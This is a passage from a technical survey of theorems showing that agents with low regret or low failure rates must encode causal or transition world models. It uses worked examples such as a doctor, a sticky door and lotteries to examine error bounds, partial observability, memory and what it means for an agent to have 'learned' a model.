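The first two ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still be certain that the infection affects the inflammation. The last two overlap, so the observer draws no arrow from the inflammation to the infection. The observer has the right graph but knows little about how common the infection is. The doctor's choices contain less information about the infection because it makes less difference than the inflammation to whether the doctor should treat.

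The ranges widen as the permitted regret grows. If the observer sees the flips at their true points, the first two ranges meet at a regret of about 0.103, and beyond that the observer can't be sure of the arrow. If the doctor's mistakes move both flips as far as possible in the directions that narrow the gap, the ranges meet at about 0.058. So if the doctor's regret may reach 0.06, the observer will be certain of the arrow in most cases but not quite all.

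Richens and Everitt draw an arrow only when the ranges don't overlap, so their procedure never adds a false one as long as the agent's regret is within the assumed bound. An observer who believes the doctor's regret is at most 0.06 when it is really 0.2 will calculate ranges that are too narrow, and may draw arrows that don't exist.

### Which links go missing

According to Richens and Everitt, the missing arrows represent weak causal relations, in which changing the cause alters the probability of the effect by at most order δ. This is correct, but the constant multiplying δ can be large, and it depends on what the agent cares about.

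Drinking from the well raises the chance of infection from 0.3 to 0.8, and infection raises the chance of inflammation by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.75. But with flips at their true points, the arrow from the well to infection disappears once the regret can exceed about 0.049, less than half the threshold for the arrow from infection to inflammation. The observer tests the well's effect by holding inflammation fixed, and infection then changes the gain from treating by at most 0.4, while inflammation changes it by 0.6 or 0.8. Small mistakes by the doctor can therefore hide quite a large change in the chance of infection.

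The error grows further up the chain. If the regret can be as high as 0.06, the doctor's choices in this test don't narrow down the probability that a patient has drunk from the well, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the formula for remote causes, the observer divides by β(c′) − β(c″), which is 0.2 here, so any error in Q becomes five times as large, and there are errors in β as well. Theorem 2 still holds, because in any particular environment the total error is proportional to δ when δ is small enough. But no single constant works for all environments, and δ may have to be very small.

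This matters for the argument about shared concepts because two imperfect doctors at the same hospital who cared about different outcomes could have equally low regret, and an observer might still recover different parts of the same causal graph from each doctor's choices.

Adding variables probably makes the problem more common. The phrase "almost all" excludes environments where an effect is exactly zero or two effects exactly cancel, but an imperfect agent's choices can also fail to reveal effects that are nearly zero. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) examines how common such near-failures are for methods that infer a graph from correlations in linear models. These methods work reliably only if every relevant correlation is larger than some threshold. For tree-shaped graphs, the proportion of possible models that break this condition approaches 1 exponentially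 fast as the number of variables grows, whatever the threshold.

The result does not carry over directly, because Richens and Everitt's observer can intervene on every variable and doesn't have to rely on correlations. But part of the concern still applies, because the chance of missing at least one link grows with the number of links. If each link in a 20-link graph independently had a 10% chance of being too weak to detect, the chance of recovering the whole graph would be only 12%.

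Theorem 2 also requires the bound on the agent's regret to hold after every shift. In the proof, Richens and Everitt apply the bound separately to each possible observation as well. This is stronger than limiting the agent's overall regret. A doctor who always gave the wrong treatment to patients with one very rare symptom would lose almost nothing on average, but would break the bound for that symptom. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) contrasts this worst-case assumption, and the assumption that the agent's policies are deterministic, with its own weaker condition on average regret. In an experiment with an agent that pursued many goals, Richens and colleagues found that recovery could stay accurate on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals. So recovery may not need the worst-case bound in practice, but Theorem 2 gives no guarantee without it.

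### Mistakes and preferences

The observer has another problem if the doctor's mistakes all go the same way. A cautious doctor who treats only when the expected gain is more than 0.06 never has regret above 0.06. But this doctor makes the same choices a perfect doctor would make if the harm from side effects were 0.46 instead of 0.4.

Suppose the observer doesn't know that the agent is cautious and assumes its choices are optimal for a cost of 0.4. The flips then give chances of inflammation of 0.09 and 0.62, instead of the true 0.25 and 0.75. They also give a chance of infection of 0 under do(Y = 0) and 0.24 under do(Y = 1), as if the inflammation affected the infection. The observer would have arrows in both directions, which a causal graph can't contain, and could at least conclude that the assumed utilities were wrong.

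The observer could do better by measuring the gains first. When both variables are fixed, there are no unknown probabilities, so the point where the doctor's choice flips between two such wards depends only on what the doctor wants. For a perfect doctor with a cost of 0.4, the choice flips when do(X = 0, Y = 0) has weight q = 0.6 in a mixture with do(X = 1, Y = 1), so the loss in the first case is two thirds of the gain in the second. Other mixtures of this kind would give all the gains up to a common scale, and the observer could then recover the causal model as before. With the cautious doctor, the same method would give the correct causal model and gains that fit a cost of 0.46. But the observer couldn't tell whether the doctor overestimated the side effects or was just reluctant to prescribe.

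Levine notes that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone without further assumptions. The measurement above depends on the assumption that the doctor chooses optimally and believes what the observer says about each ward.

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) consider a decision maker who ranks interventions, and who might, for example, prefer clearing a patient's infection to reducing the inflammation. They show that if the rankings satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution over the background factors and a utility function that together explain all of them. They also work out when the causal model is unique. Richens and Everitt's doctor, by contrast, has known utilities and responds to interventions that somebody else has made.

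### A simulation with two variables

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, X and Y, and an agent that, like the doctor, chose between two decisions. They randomly chose the joint distribution, the utilities, and whether the arrow ran from X to Y or from Y to X. To simulate an imperfect agent, they calculated the best decision after each shift and let the agent pick at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound.

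When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors in the recovered probabilities grew as the bound became looser, but apparently less than proportionally. Richens and Everitt conclude that even agents that generalise rather weakly can be used to discover causal structure.

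A 30% bound can be strict, because it is a percentage of the difference between the two decisions before any shift, which may be small. On the doctor's ordinary ward, treating everybody is better than treating nobody by only 0.075, so a 30% bound would allow a regret of 0.0225. This is well below the 0.058 at which the observer might begin to doubt the arrow.

The simulated agent's mistakes are also unusually harmless. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin whenever q is between 0.635 and 0.776. An observer who draws many values of q at random will see "treat" on all the draws below 0.635 and about half of those in between, or 0.706 of the total, which is exactly the true flip. The mistakes on the two sides of the flip cancel, except where the coin-toss range extends past q = 1. The cautious doctor's mistakes would not cancel, because they all shift the estimated flip in the same direction. An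 agent that had learned a slightly wrong rule would probably be more like the cautious doctor.

Every environment in the simulation had an arrow, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often the procedure would wrongly draw one between two unrelated variables. The published pseudocode would almost always make this mistake, because it draws an arrow from X to Y unless two estimated probabilities are exactly equal, and estimates from random samples almost never are. The program that produced the results presumably allowed some tolerance or compared the sizes of the two effects.

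The environments were also too small to test the backward part of the procedure. Both variables affected the utility directly, so the observer never had to use one estimated probability to calculate another, which is where errors build up. Richens and Everitt also calculated the agent's decisions from the true causal model and then added mistakes, rather than using a trained agent. The simulation is good evidence that recovery degrades gradually in the simplest interesting case when the mistakes are random, but it doesn't show how the procedure would perform with 20 variables or whether any trained agent is robust enough for it to work.

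The observer also needs to ask many questions, even if the agent is perfect. With 10,000 random values of q, the estimate of the flip for do(X = 0) will usually be accurate to within about 0.01, and the chance of inflammation to within about 0.02. The same number of draws would give the share of patients who have drunk from the well only to within about 0.08, even if the observer already knew exactly how the well affects infection. Repeatedly halving the interval would take far fewer questions, but it requires an agent that always gives the same answer to the same question, because one wrong answer near the beginning would send the search to the wrong half.

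The proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming that the observer can learn the agent's exact policy for as many shifts as necessary. In practice, the observer might see only one action at a time from an agent that sometimes acts at random. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would determine the graph and the probabilities to a given accuracy in that case, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. Levine suggests starting with two-variable diagrams, because one can calculate exactly which causal models fit the agent's observed behaviour.

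## Agents that change their environment or pursue many goals

The 2024 theorem covers a single decision that does not change the relevant environment, like the doctor's or the sailor's. Later theorems cover agents such as robots and drivers, which change their surroundings and make one decision after another. Ceriscioli and Mohan's theorem for mediated tasks shows that an agent needs a causal model if it chooses well however outsiders tamper with its environment. The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that achieve many different goals in an environment that nobody tampers with. It reaches the weaker conclusion that such agents need a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action.

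### When the decision affects what matters

Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, calls the unmediated tasks of the 2024 theorem "a very limited set of decision tasks". Controlling a lawn sprinkler is a simple task outside that set. The controller knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the grass is wet, and the controller's utility is higher if the grass is wet and lower if it has used the sprinkler. The task is mediated because the decision affects the wetness of the grass, which in turn affects utility.

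The 2024 procedure fails here because each option now has its own distribution. Ceriscioli and Mohan solve this by having the observer intervene between the decision and the utility. In their example from the last section, an agent earns a point if its decision, 0 or 1, matches a hidden variable Y. The decision affects X, which affects Y. But while the observer holds X at 0, the agent can't change Y. The task is temporarily unmediated, so the observer can proceed as with the doctor.

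The observer can then use the flips, at q = 5/7 with X held at 0 and q = 5/9 with X held at 1, to work out all the probabilities for Y and see that X affects Y. This calculation assumes a perfect agent, so it illustrates the algorithm but isn't evidence about any trained system.

The interventions cut off the agent's influence on X, so the flips contain no information about that influence. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else directly affects them, and with what probabilities. An agent could hardly do well in a mediated task without knowing what its own actions do, but the procedure takes this part of the model as an input rather than recovering it from the agent's choices.

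Most of the other assumptions are the same as in the 2024 theorem. Ceriscioli and Mohan also assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that happen to cancel exactly. This excludes many of the cases that the 2024 theorem excluded with the phrase "almost all".

Their May 2025 workshop paper also makes a quite restrictive assumption, that no single decision is best for every fixed combination of the variables in the utility function. In an unmediated task this is the same as domain dependence, but in a mediated task it is stricter, and the sprinkler task seems to violate it. Suppose wet grass adds 1 to utility and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.3. If the grass is fixed as either wet or dry, running the sprinkler only subtracts 0.3, so leaving it off is always best. Yet the task does have domain dependence, because the controller should run the sprinkler in a drought and leave it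 off in a monsoon. The same problem arises whenever an action's only direct effect on utility is a fixed penalty, which is true of a lot of what people and machines do.

An observer could avoid this problem by fixing the rain instead of the wetness. If the sprinkler always wets the grass, running it gains 0.7 on a day when somebody has prevented rain and loses 0.3 when somebody has made it rain. The observer knows both figures in advance, because the sprinkler's effects are among the inputs, and can mix these days with days in a given month to find that month's chance of rain. So the conclusion probably holds for more tasks than the assumption covers.

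The algorithm, which Ceriscioli and Mohan call LearnCID, works backwards from the utility like the 2024 procedure, but skips the variables that the decision directly affects. The observer can enter causal links they already know by giving a complete list of a variable's direct causes. In an environment with 20 yes-or-no variables, an observer who knows all three direct causes of one variable needs to try only eight settings for it, instead of more than half a million. A wrong list would also cause errors for variables further back, because the observer uses the probabilities for each variable to calculate those for the variables behind it.

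### Other agents and repeated decisions

In a second worked example, two agents have the same utility function. One decides without seeing anything, and the other first sees a variable Z. The observer questions only the first agent and treats the second as a variable in the environment that responds to Z by some fixed rule. Changing Z while holding X constant doesn't affect the probability of Y, but changing X while holding Z constant does, so X is a direct cause of Y and Z is not. With the complete model, the observer can calculate the best policy for the second agent, although that agent has never shown any skill. The final version of the paper gives conditions under which one robust agent is enough for this.

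The second agent must keep following the same rule while the observer tests the first agent. If the second agent is a person who changes their habits after hearing about each intervention, the observer will study a slightly different environment each time.

The method also extends to agents that act repeatedly and see only part of the state. The observer draws two successive time steps as one diagram, treats the earlier decision as another variable with a fixed rule, and recovers the causal links both within a step and between steps. This works only if the environment's rules stay the same. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but makes almost no difference in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. An observer who studied two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect the soil. The diagram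 also includes only the reward at the later step, so the observer must learn which decision is best for that reward alone, but an agent that plans ahead might sacrifice some of it for a larger reward later.

The algorithm relies on an agent that never makes mistakes. Ceriscioli lists agents with bounded performance as one setting where researchers could develop further methods.

### Many goals in one environment

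Richens and colleagues keep the agent in a single environment and vary its goals, without using interventions. For example, the agent could be a robot in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The building has a finite number of states, the robot can see the current state and can reach any state from any other, and the probabilities never change.

A goal is a list of conditions that the agent must meet in order, and each must be met now, at the next step or eventually. The number of conditions is the goal's **depth**, n. An either-or goal combines two or more lists, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option is the one more likely to work, so the robot's choice carries information about the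 environment.

An agent has **failure rate** δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve such a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

To learn about the sticky door from the robot's behaviour, the observer gives the robot goals that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or press the green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these. The door will open at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so a perfect robot presses green when k is 0, 1 or 2, and red when k is 3 or more. From the switch at 3, the observer can infer that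 the median number of openings is three. The median of such a count is always within one of its mean, so the door must open on between 20% and 40% of pushes.

A robot that makes mistakes might switch at the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could press red at k = 2, because 0.38 is just over 60% of 0.62, the chance of more than two openings. But it would have to press green at k = 1, where the chances are 0.15 and 0.85. As the number of pushes increases, the share of them that open the door varies less from one attempt to the next, so the possible range for the switch shrinks as a proportion of the total. For any transition probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

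$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for every depth n greater than 1. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.033 at a depth of 501. Depth can make up for a lot of failure. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, still has an error of at most 0.1 at a depth of 501.

The observer sets the goals here, so the observer doesn't need to know the agent's utility function in advance, which was necessary in the sailor example. This setup fits an AI system that follows instructions much better than it fits a person with their own aims. The agent needs to be good at only a small fraction of all possible goals, since the proof uses about n of them for each transition.

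### What the error bound allows an agent to miss

The probabilities of rare events are hard to recover. If P = 0.01, with the same failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error could be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. Such an agent might know nothing about an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the true probability would take goals with about 22,000 steps. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited horizon or some failures may need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

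Deeper goals also help only if the agent remains good at them. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a common type of agent, one that is deterministic and decides from its current state and goal alone. They prove that no imperfect agent of this type can keep its failure rate below any fixed level as goals become deeper without limit. Failures can build up over many steps. A robot that does 1% worse than the best possible robot at every step of a 100-step task will succeed only about 37% as often. If its failure rate grows with depth in this way, the lowest error the 2025 formula can guarantee for P = 0.5 is about 0.12, at a depth of around 100. Beyond that depth, the added failures outweigh the benefit of deeper goals.

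Lu and colleagues respond by giving up on the environment as a whole. An AI agent that shops online may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, and be hopeless at many things that don't matter. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is δ, with δ below 0.5, the error is at most

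$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.043 at a depth of 51, less than half the 2025 bound, and 0.032 at a depth of 501, about the same as the 2025 bound. The second term doesn't shrink with depth, so the 2025 bound is tighter for very deep goals. The algorithm that issues the certificates also needs each transition's true probability as an input. A tester who already knows the environment can therefore use it to check an agent, but it can't certify knowledge that only the agent has.

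The goals can be much simpler. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of events, while *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses goals that cover only two. For example, the observer could ask the robot to choose between the door opening on the first push and the door staying shut for the first s pushes. The door stays shut with probability 0.34 when s = 3 and 0.24 when s = 4, so the robot should choose staying shut in the first case and opening in the second. These two choices place the door's true probability of opening between 0.276 and 0.318. With goals of this kind, the error of a deterministic agent falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

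### Agents with only immediate goals

The 2025 bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that this is not just a weakness of their method. An agent can be optimal for every goal that it must achieve with its next action even if its policy places no limits on any transition probability.

This is because an agent's choices can't rule out an environment in which every action has exactly the same effects. Anything the agent does there is optimal for its immediate goals, and the shared effect could have any probability between 0 and 1. At most, the choices show which action is more likely to succeed, not how likely either one is. The either-or goals avoid this problem because the robot has to compare the door with a stated number of openings.

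The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from agents that simply react to it. The theorems don't rule out such agents, provided they don't have to handle long tasks. The doctor also made only a single decision, but the observer could recover probabilities by mixing interventions in known proportions. Either many environments or many steps can provide the necessary comparisons.

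### Why many goals demand less causal knowledge

An agent can succeed at many goals in one environment without knowing the causal links between things that happen at the same moment. Suppose that each day the needle and the weather have the probabilities in the harbour table, whatever happened the day before. A sailor who knows the table can plan for goals such as "wait for a calm day with a high needle, then for a stormy day". These plans work equally well whether the weather moves the needle or the needle causes the weather, because the transition model is the same in both cases.

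Richens and colleagues illustrate the general point with a state of two variables, X and Y. An agent can plan optimally for all the goals using the joint probability of the next X and Y, given the current state and action. Almost any set of these probabilities is compatible with either X causing Y or Y causing X. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

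The transition model contains some causal information because it includes what happens after each of the agent's own actions. If the sailor could jam the needle at low, the model would have to include the chance of a storm on a day with a jammed needle, which would settle the direction of causation. What an agent must know about causes therefore depends on what it can do. Two agents in the same building, one with hands and one without, could both excel at their goals but need to learn different amounts about how the building works. Richens and colleagues leave to future work the question of exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to succeed at many goals.

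### A test with 20 states, and success on average

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where most transitions were impossible. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and ran the experiment ten times with different records. At every goal depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

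The recovered models were still accurate on average. The researchers measured each agent's competence by the greatest goal depth at which its average failure rate stayed within 4%. The models' average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, so quadrupling the depth roughly halved the error. But the environment had only twenty states and met the theorem's assumptions about the environment exactly.

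In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proves a version that requires only low average regret and allows the agent to randomize its actions. The proof relies on the fact that an agent with low regret can rarely bet on the less likely outcome when the odds are clear, but can do so more often when they are close. Suppose the chance of a storm is 80%, and an agent bets on calm weather with probability w. Its chance of winning is 0.8 − 0.6w, so it loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible chance, 0.8. If its regret, measured as this fraction, is 0.06, it bets on calm only 8% of the time. If the chance of a storm were 55%, the same regret would let it bet on calm a third of the time.

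For the sticky door, the observer now adds up the probabilities that the robot presses green at each value of k, instead of looking for a single switch. Nayebi's bound on the average error has two main terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the other is always at least as large as the average regret. The second term remains however deep the goals are, because an agent with an average regret of 2% could fail at every goal that tests a particular 2% of transitions, and the observer would learn nothing reliable about those transitions. Average success therefore guarantees an accurate model only on average, and that average depends on which goals the tester included.

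Cifuentes also allows agents to act at random, but keeps the worst-case requirement and needs a failure rate below one half. A robot that always tossed a coin between the red and green buttons would pick the better button half the time, so it would have at least half the best possible chance of success. Its failure rate would never exceed one half, even though its choices would contain no information about the door.

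### Interventions but not counterfactuals

If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the recovered transition model can be used to answer questions on the second level of Pearl's ladder, such as what will probably happen if the agent pushes the door. Nayebi proves that the model isn't generally enough to answer questions on the third level, even if the agent is perfect at all the goals in the proof.

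Suppose a doctor can give either of two drugs, and each cures half of all patients. In one world, the same patients respond to both drugs. In another, every patient responds to exactly one of them. The transition model is the same in both worlds, and so is the best policy for any goal that depends on how many patients recover. But if a patient took the first drug and didn't recover, the second drug would also have failed in the first world, whereas it would have worked in the second. We can't tell from the doctor's success which world is the real one. In an environment without chance, though, knowing the outcome of each action is enough to know what would have happened under a different action.

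This matters for the argument from shared models to shared values, because people often judge harm and blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Two agents could agree completely about the effects of both drugs but still disagree about whether the doctor's choice harmed this patient.

### When the agent sees only part of the environment

The door procedure relies on the robot returning to the same state and trying again. If the robot can't see the state, it may be at a different door that looks the same, and its success rate will be a mixture of several unknown probabilities. Different hidden environments can then lead to the same choices.

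Nayebi therefore sets out to recover the probabilities of tests instead of the hidden causes. A **test** consists of a sequence of actions and a possible set of resulting observations, and the agent bets on whether those observations will occur. An agent that knows the probability of each test knows what to expect, whatever the hidden causes are.

Simple bets reveal little about these probabilities. An agent should bet on a storm whether the chance of one is 60% or 90%, so its choice shows only that the chance is above one half. Asking about more tests doesn't necessarily help. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the best bet is the same for every possible test.

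The solution is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the storm and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then repeat the offer with different lotteries. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and the chance of a storm is 62%. A perfect agent prefers the storm to the six lotteries up to 55%, and prefers the other four to the storm. The observer therefore estimates the chance of a storm as six out of ten, or 60%. With ten lotteries, the error for a perfect agent is never more than 5 percentage points. Like the ward of patients with both conditions in the doctor example, the lottery gives the observer something to compare the unknown probability with.

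Mistakes are costly here. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, Nayebi bounds the average squared error by

$$2\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and an average regret of only 1%, the bound allows a typical error of 0.15. Adding lotteries would barely lower that figure, because almost all of it comes from the regret.

Cifuentes reaches a seemingly stronger conclusion, that even an agent with limited sight must know the true transition probabilities. The difference arises because Cifuentes defines goals by the true states, which the agent may never see, and sets no time limit. After its first decision, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts at the transition in question. Only the first decision takes skill, and it requires knowing the true probability. As Cifuentes points out, such an agent could achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals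 concerned only what the agent observes, a completely blind agent could be optimal without any model of the hidden world. The theorem also doesn't explain how a blind agent could have learned the probabilities.

### What an agent must remember

An agent that sees only part of its environment also has to remember things. Suppose a low reading on a dial usually means an 80% chance of a storm, but on some days somebody swaps the labels, so that a low reading means a 20% chance. When the reading is low, a sailor who saw the swap should bet on calm weather, and one who saw that nobody touched the dial should bet on a storm. If the two situations are equally common and the sailor forgets whether the labels were swapped, any way of betting wins half the time on average, compared with 80% for a sailor who remembers. The regret is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 0.375. Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this.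 If an agent's memory treats two histories as the same when they call for opposite and confident bets, the agent must incur regret in proportion to how often this happens. The same theorem leads to a result about when two agents' memories must match.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) drop the 2024 condition that the agent is told about every shift. Their agent must work in several environments without being told which one it is in, so it has to infer what it needs from its experience so far.

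For example, a robot might work in two buildings with identical halls. The charger is to the left of the hall in one building and to the right in the other, and the robot passes things that differ between the buildings on its way to the hall. If it reaches the hall every time and loses a point for each wrong turn, an average loss of at most 0.1 points means that it turns the wrong way at most 10% of the time. Its memory must therefore differ between the two buildings. By Yamin and colleagues' bound, ignoring any discount for later rewards, someone who could read the robot's memory in the hall could tell which building it was in at least 90% of the time.

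A memory that contained only "turn left" or "turn right" would be enough, but it would be far less than a model of the building. Yamin and colleagues show that if the memory contains enough to predict how well the agent could do on a range of additional one-step goals, it also contains an approximate model of each action's immediate effects. That condition is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the robot's success in finding the charger, so the conclusion is considerably weaker without the messenger.

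### Choosing a theorem

The table matches each kind of agent with the result that applies to it.

| Agent | Main assumption | What it must have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one decision that doesn't change the relevant environment (Richens and Everitt) | Low regret under every mixture of local interventions | The causal model, approximately |
| Makes a decision that changes the environment (Ceriscioli and Mohan) | Best choices under the same shifts, with the decision's direct effects already known to the observer | The rest of the causal model |
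| Sees everything and pursues many goals (Richens and colleagues) | Bounded failure rate on goals up to depth n | The transition model, but not causal links within a moment |
| Pursues only immediate goals (Richens and colleagues) | Best choices for all such goals | No particular transition probabilities |
| Is reliable only in some parts of the environment (Lu and colleagues) | Low failure rate on goals that isolate one transition | The probability of that transition |
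| Sees everything, may act at random and makes some bad mistakes (*What Capable Agents Must Know*) | Low average regret over a stated set of goals | The transition model, on average |
| Sees only part of the state, with goals about observations (*What Capable Agents Must Know*) | Low average regret on bets at many thresholds | The probabilities of future observations in the tests |
| Sees only part of the state, with goals about true states (Cifuentes) | Failure rate below one half and no time limit | The transition model |
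| Doesn't know which environment it is in (Yamin and colleagues) | Near-best results in all of them, where some require different actions in the same state | Enough to tell those environments apart |

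## What it means to say the agent has learned the model

All these theorems conclude that an agent has learned something about its environment. Someone who says that the doctor has learned how infection affects inflammation could mean any of three things:

1. An observer who knew what the doctor would do on every possible ward could work out how infection affects inflammation.
2. The doctor's memory contains this information.
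3. The doctor uses it to decide whether to treat.

The theorems prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues say their result establishes "a world model encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", and supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The 2024 paper describes the policy and the causal model as informationally equivalent, meaning that anyone who knows the utilities can compute each from the other.

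The second claim can also be true when the first is false. A doctor might know exactly how the two conditions affect each other but be so bad at arithmetic that their choices reveal very little of what they know. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can miss such knowledge.

### A doctor with a rule book

Suppose a doctor knows no medicine but owns a book that lists whether to treat after every possible shift. A local intervention can leave a condition alone, make everybody have it, make nobody have it, or swap the people who have it with those who don't. With two conditions, there are 16 combinations. Covering every mixture of two of these combinations, in steps of a thousandth, would take about 120,000 entries. Covering mixtures of all 16 would take about 10³³. The theorem sets no limit on an agent's size, so the doctor would count as a robust agent if the book were complete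 and correct. An observer who asked the doctor enough questions would find the arrow from infection to inflammation, although no entry in the book mentions it.

The information must come from the book, not from the observer's procedure. The observer would follow the same procedure at the second hospital, where inflammation causes infection, and would get a different answer, yet only the book differs between the two cases. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about their own algorithm, which is the same for every agent and every environment that meets their assumptions.

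So the book contains the causal information, but it is spread over many entries, and no part of the book corresponds to the arrow. This makes the book harder to update. If a new drug reduced the chance that an infected patient has inflammation from 0.75 to 0.6, a doctor with a causal model would have to change one number, while the book's owner would have to correct entries throughout. If the painkiller's side effects became milder, the book would be no help until its owner had carried out the observer's whole procedure and calculated new choices.

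Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that their theorem could explain how AI systems trained for narrow purposes acquire general abilities. In their explanation, a system needs a causal model to do well in many environments, and can then use the model for other tasks. The information would be sufficient for those tasks, but the book's owner couldn't use it for them. The explanation therefore needs the third claim, which the theorem doesn't establish.

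No real agent could carry a book with 10³³ entries, but limited memory wouldn't force it to store a causal model, because there are much shorter alternatives to the book. The doctor can't see either condition, so the expected gain from treating on a mixed ward is the average of the gains on the unmixed wards, weighted by their proportions. A doctor who memorised the 16 unmixed gains and averaged them this way would choose perfectly after every mixture, again without storing anything that corresponds to an arrow. The causal model needs only seven numbers, which are three probabilities and the four gains for the possible combinations of conditions.

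The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For 20 yes-or-no variables, the list of gains would have more than a trillion entries, while a causal model in which no variable has more than three direct causes needs at most 160 probabilities. This is a good reason to expect agents with limited memory to store something like a causal model in complicated environments. But this reasoning depends on assumptions about memory that the theorems don't make.

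### Objections to the word "learned"

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects that the theorem is only about behaviour, while having a world model depends on how a mind works inside. A mind has a world model if some part of it represents the environment and the rest of the mind uses that part. The post compares the theorem to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that if a person's bets satisfy certain axioms, an economist can construct a utility function that fits them. It doesn't follow that the person has this function in their head and calculates with it.

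The post adds that the recovered model depends on the observer's list of variables. An observer who asked a person about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness would recover a different graph than if they asked the same person about dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The post therefore describes the model as an implicit, behavioural one over a given set of variables.

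In the comments, one of the two researchers replied to the post's complaint that the agent is told about each shift, but not to this objection. The 2025 paper accepts much of this objection. It defines a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, however the agent came to encode it, so even a rule book could qualify. Richens and Everitt similarly put "understanding" in quotation marks when they write that robust control requires it, and explain that they mean having learned a causal model. Their conclusions are correct on these definitions. But the objection still applies to anyone who reads the words in their everyday sense, as the argument about shared concepts encourages people to do. For example, two people who owned identical rule books wouldn't obviously share the concept of an infection.

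"Learned" also suggests that the agent got the information from experience. The theorems don't show this either, because the agent could have inherited the information or received it from a designer. The extreme case is Cifuentes's blind agent, which could hardly have discovered the transition probabilities through observation.

An agent could in principle also get the information by luck, but someone who filled in a book of 120,000 entries by tossing coins would have only a 1 in 2¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right. In practice, a neural network that starts with random settings can only get the information from its training data and the assumptions built into the network and its training. "Learned" is a fair word for this if it refers to the information and not to how the network stores it.

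### Learning after the shift instead of before

A doctor could also make good decisions on every ward without any prior causal knowledge. In an appendix, Richens and Everitt let the doctor in their pain relief example adapt by trial and error, giving the painkiller to patients at random and watching their symptoms. This doctor doesn't need to know that infections exist. If treated patients do better on average, the doctor treats everybody; otherwise, the doctor treats nobody.

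An observer who saw only the final policy on each ward could still recover the whole causal model. But the doctor would have learned only a little from the patients on each ward and could forget it before moving to the next, so the observer might be the only one who ever has the complete model.

This method can require many patients. If somebody has cleared all the infections, treatment makes patients worse off by 0.25 on average, and a handful of trials is usually enough to notice. On a mixed ward near the point where the best decision flips, the average difference might be only 0.01, and the doctor would have to treat about 8,000 patients to be reasonably sure whether treatment helps or harms. The theorem counts only the regret of the final policy, so these trials don't add to it.

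Richens and Everitt's main theorems allow this because they describe the agent as a **policy oracle**, which is anything that returns a policy for each shift. The definition leaves open how the oracle produces the policy so that it includes learners that get new data in each environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan also use policy oracles, so their theorem has the same gap. The imitating network that Lampinen and colleagues trained is a real example of this gap. It had learned how to experiment, but had to discover each new causal graph from its own experiments.

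Corollary 1 in the 2024 paper closes the gap. It covers the case where the agent finds out which shift has occurred and has to choose well without retraining. For example, a doctor who moves to a new ward hears that somebody has cleared the infections, but not how this affected the inflammation. Because the doctor can't experiment, they must already know whatever else a good decision requires.

The ban on retraining is essential because a policy that takes the shift as an input could also describe the final choices of a doctor who had spent a month experimenting after the shift. For the corollary to show that the agent had the information beforehand, the agent's rule for responding to shifts must have been in place before the shift happened.

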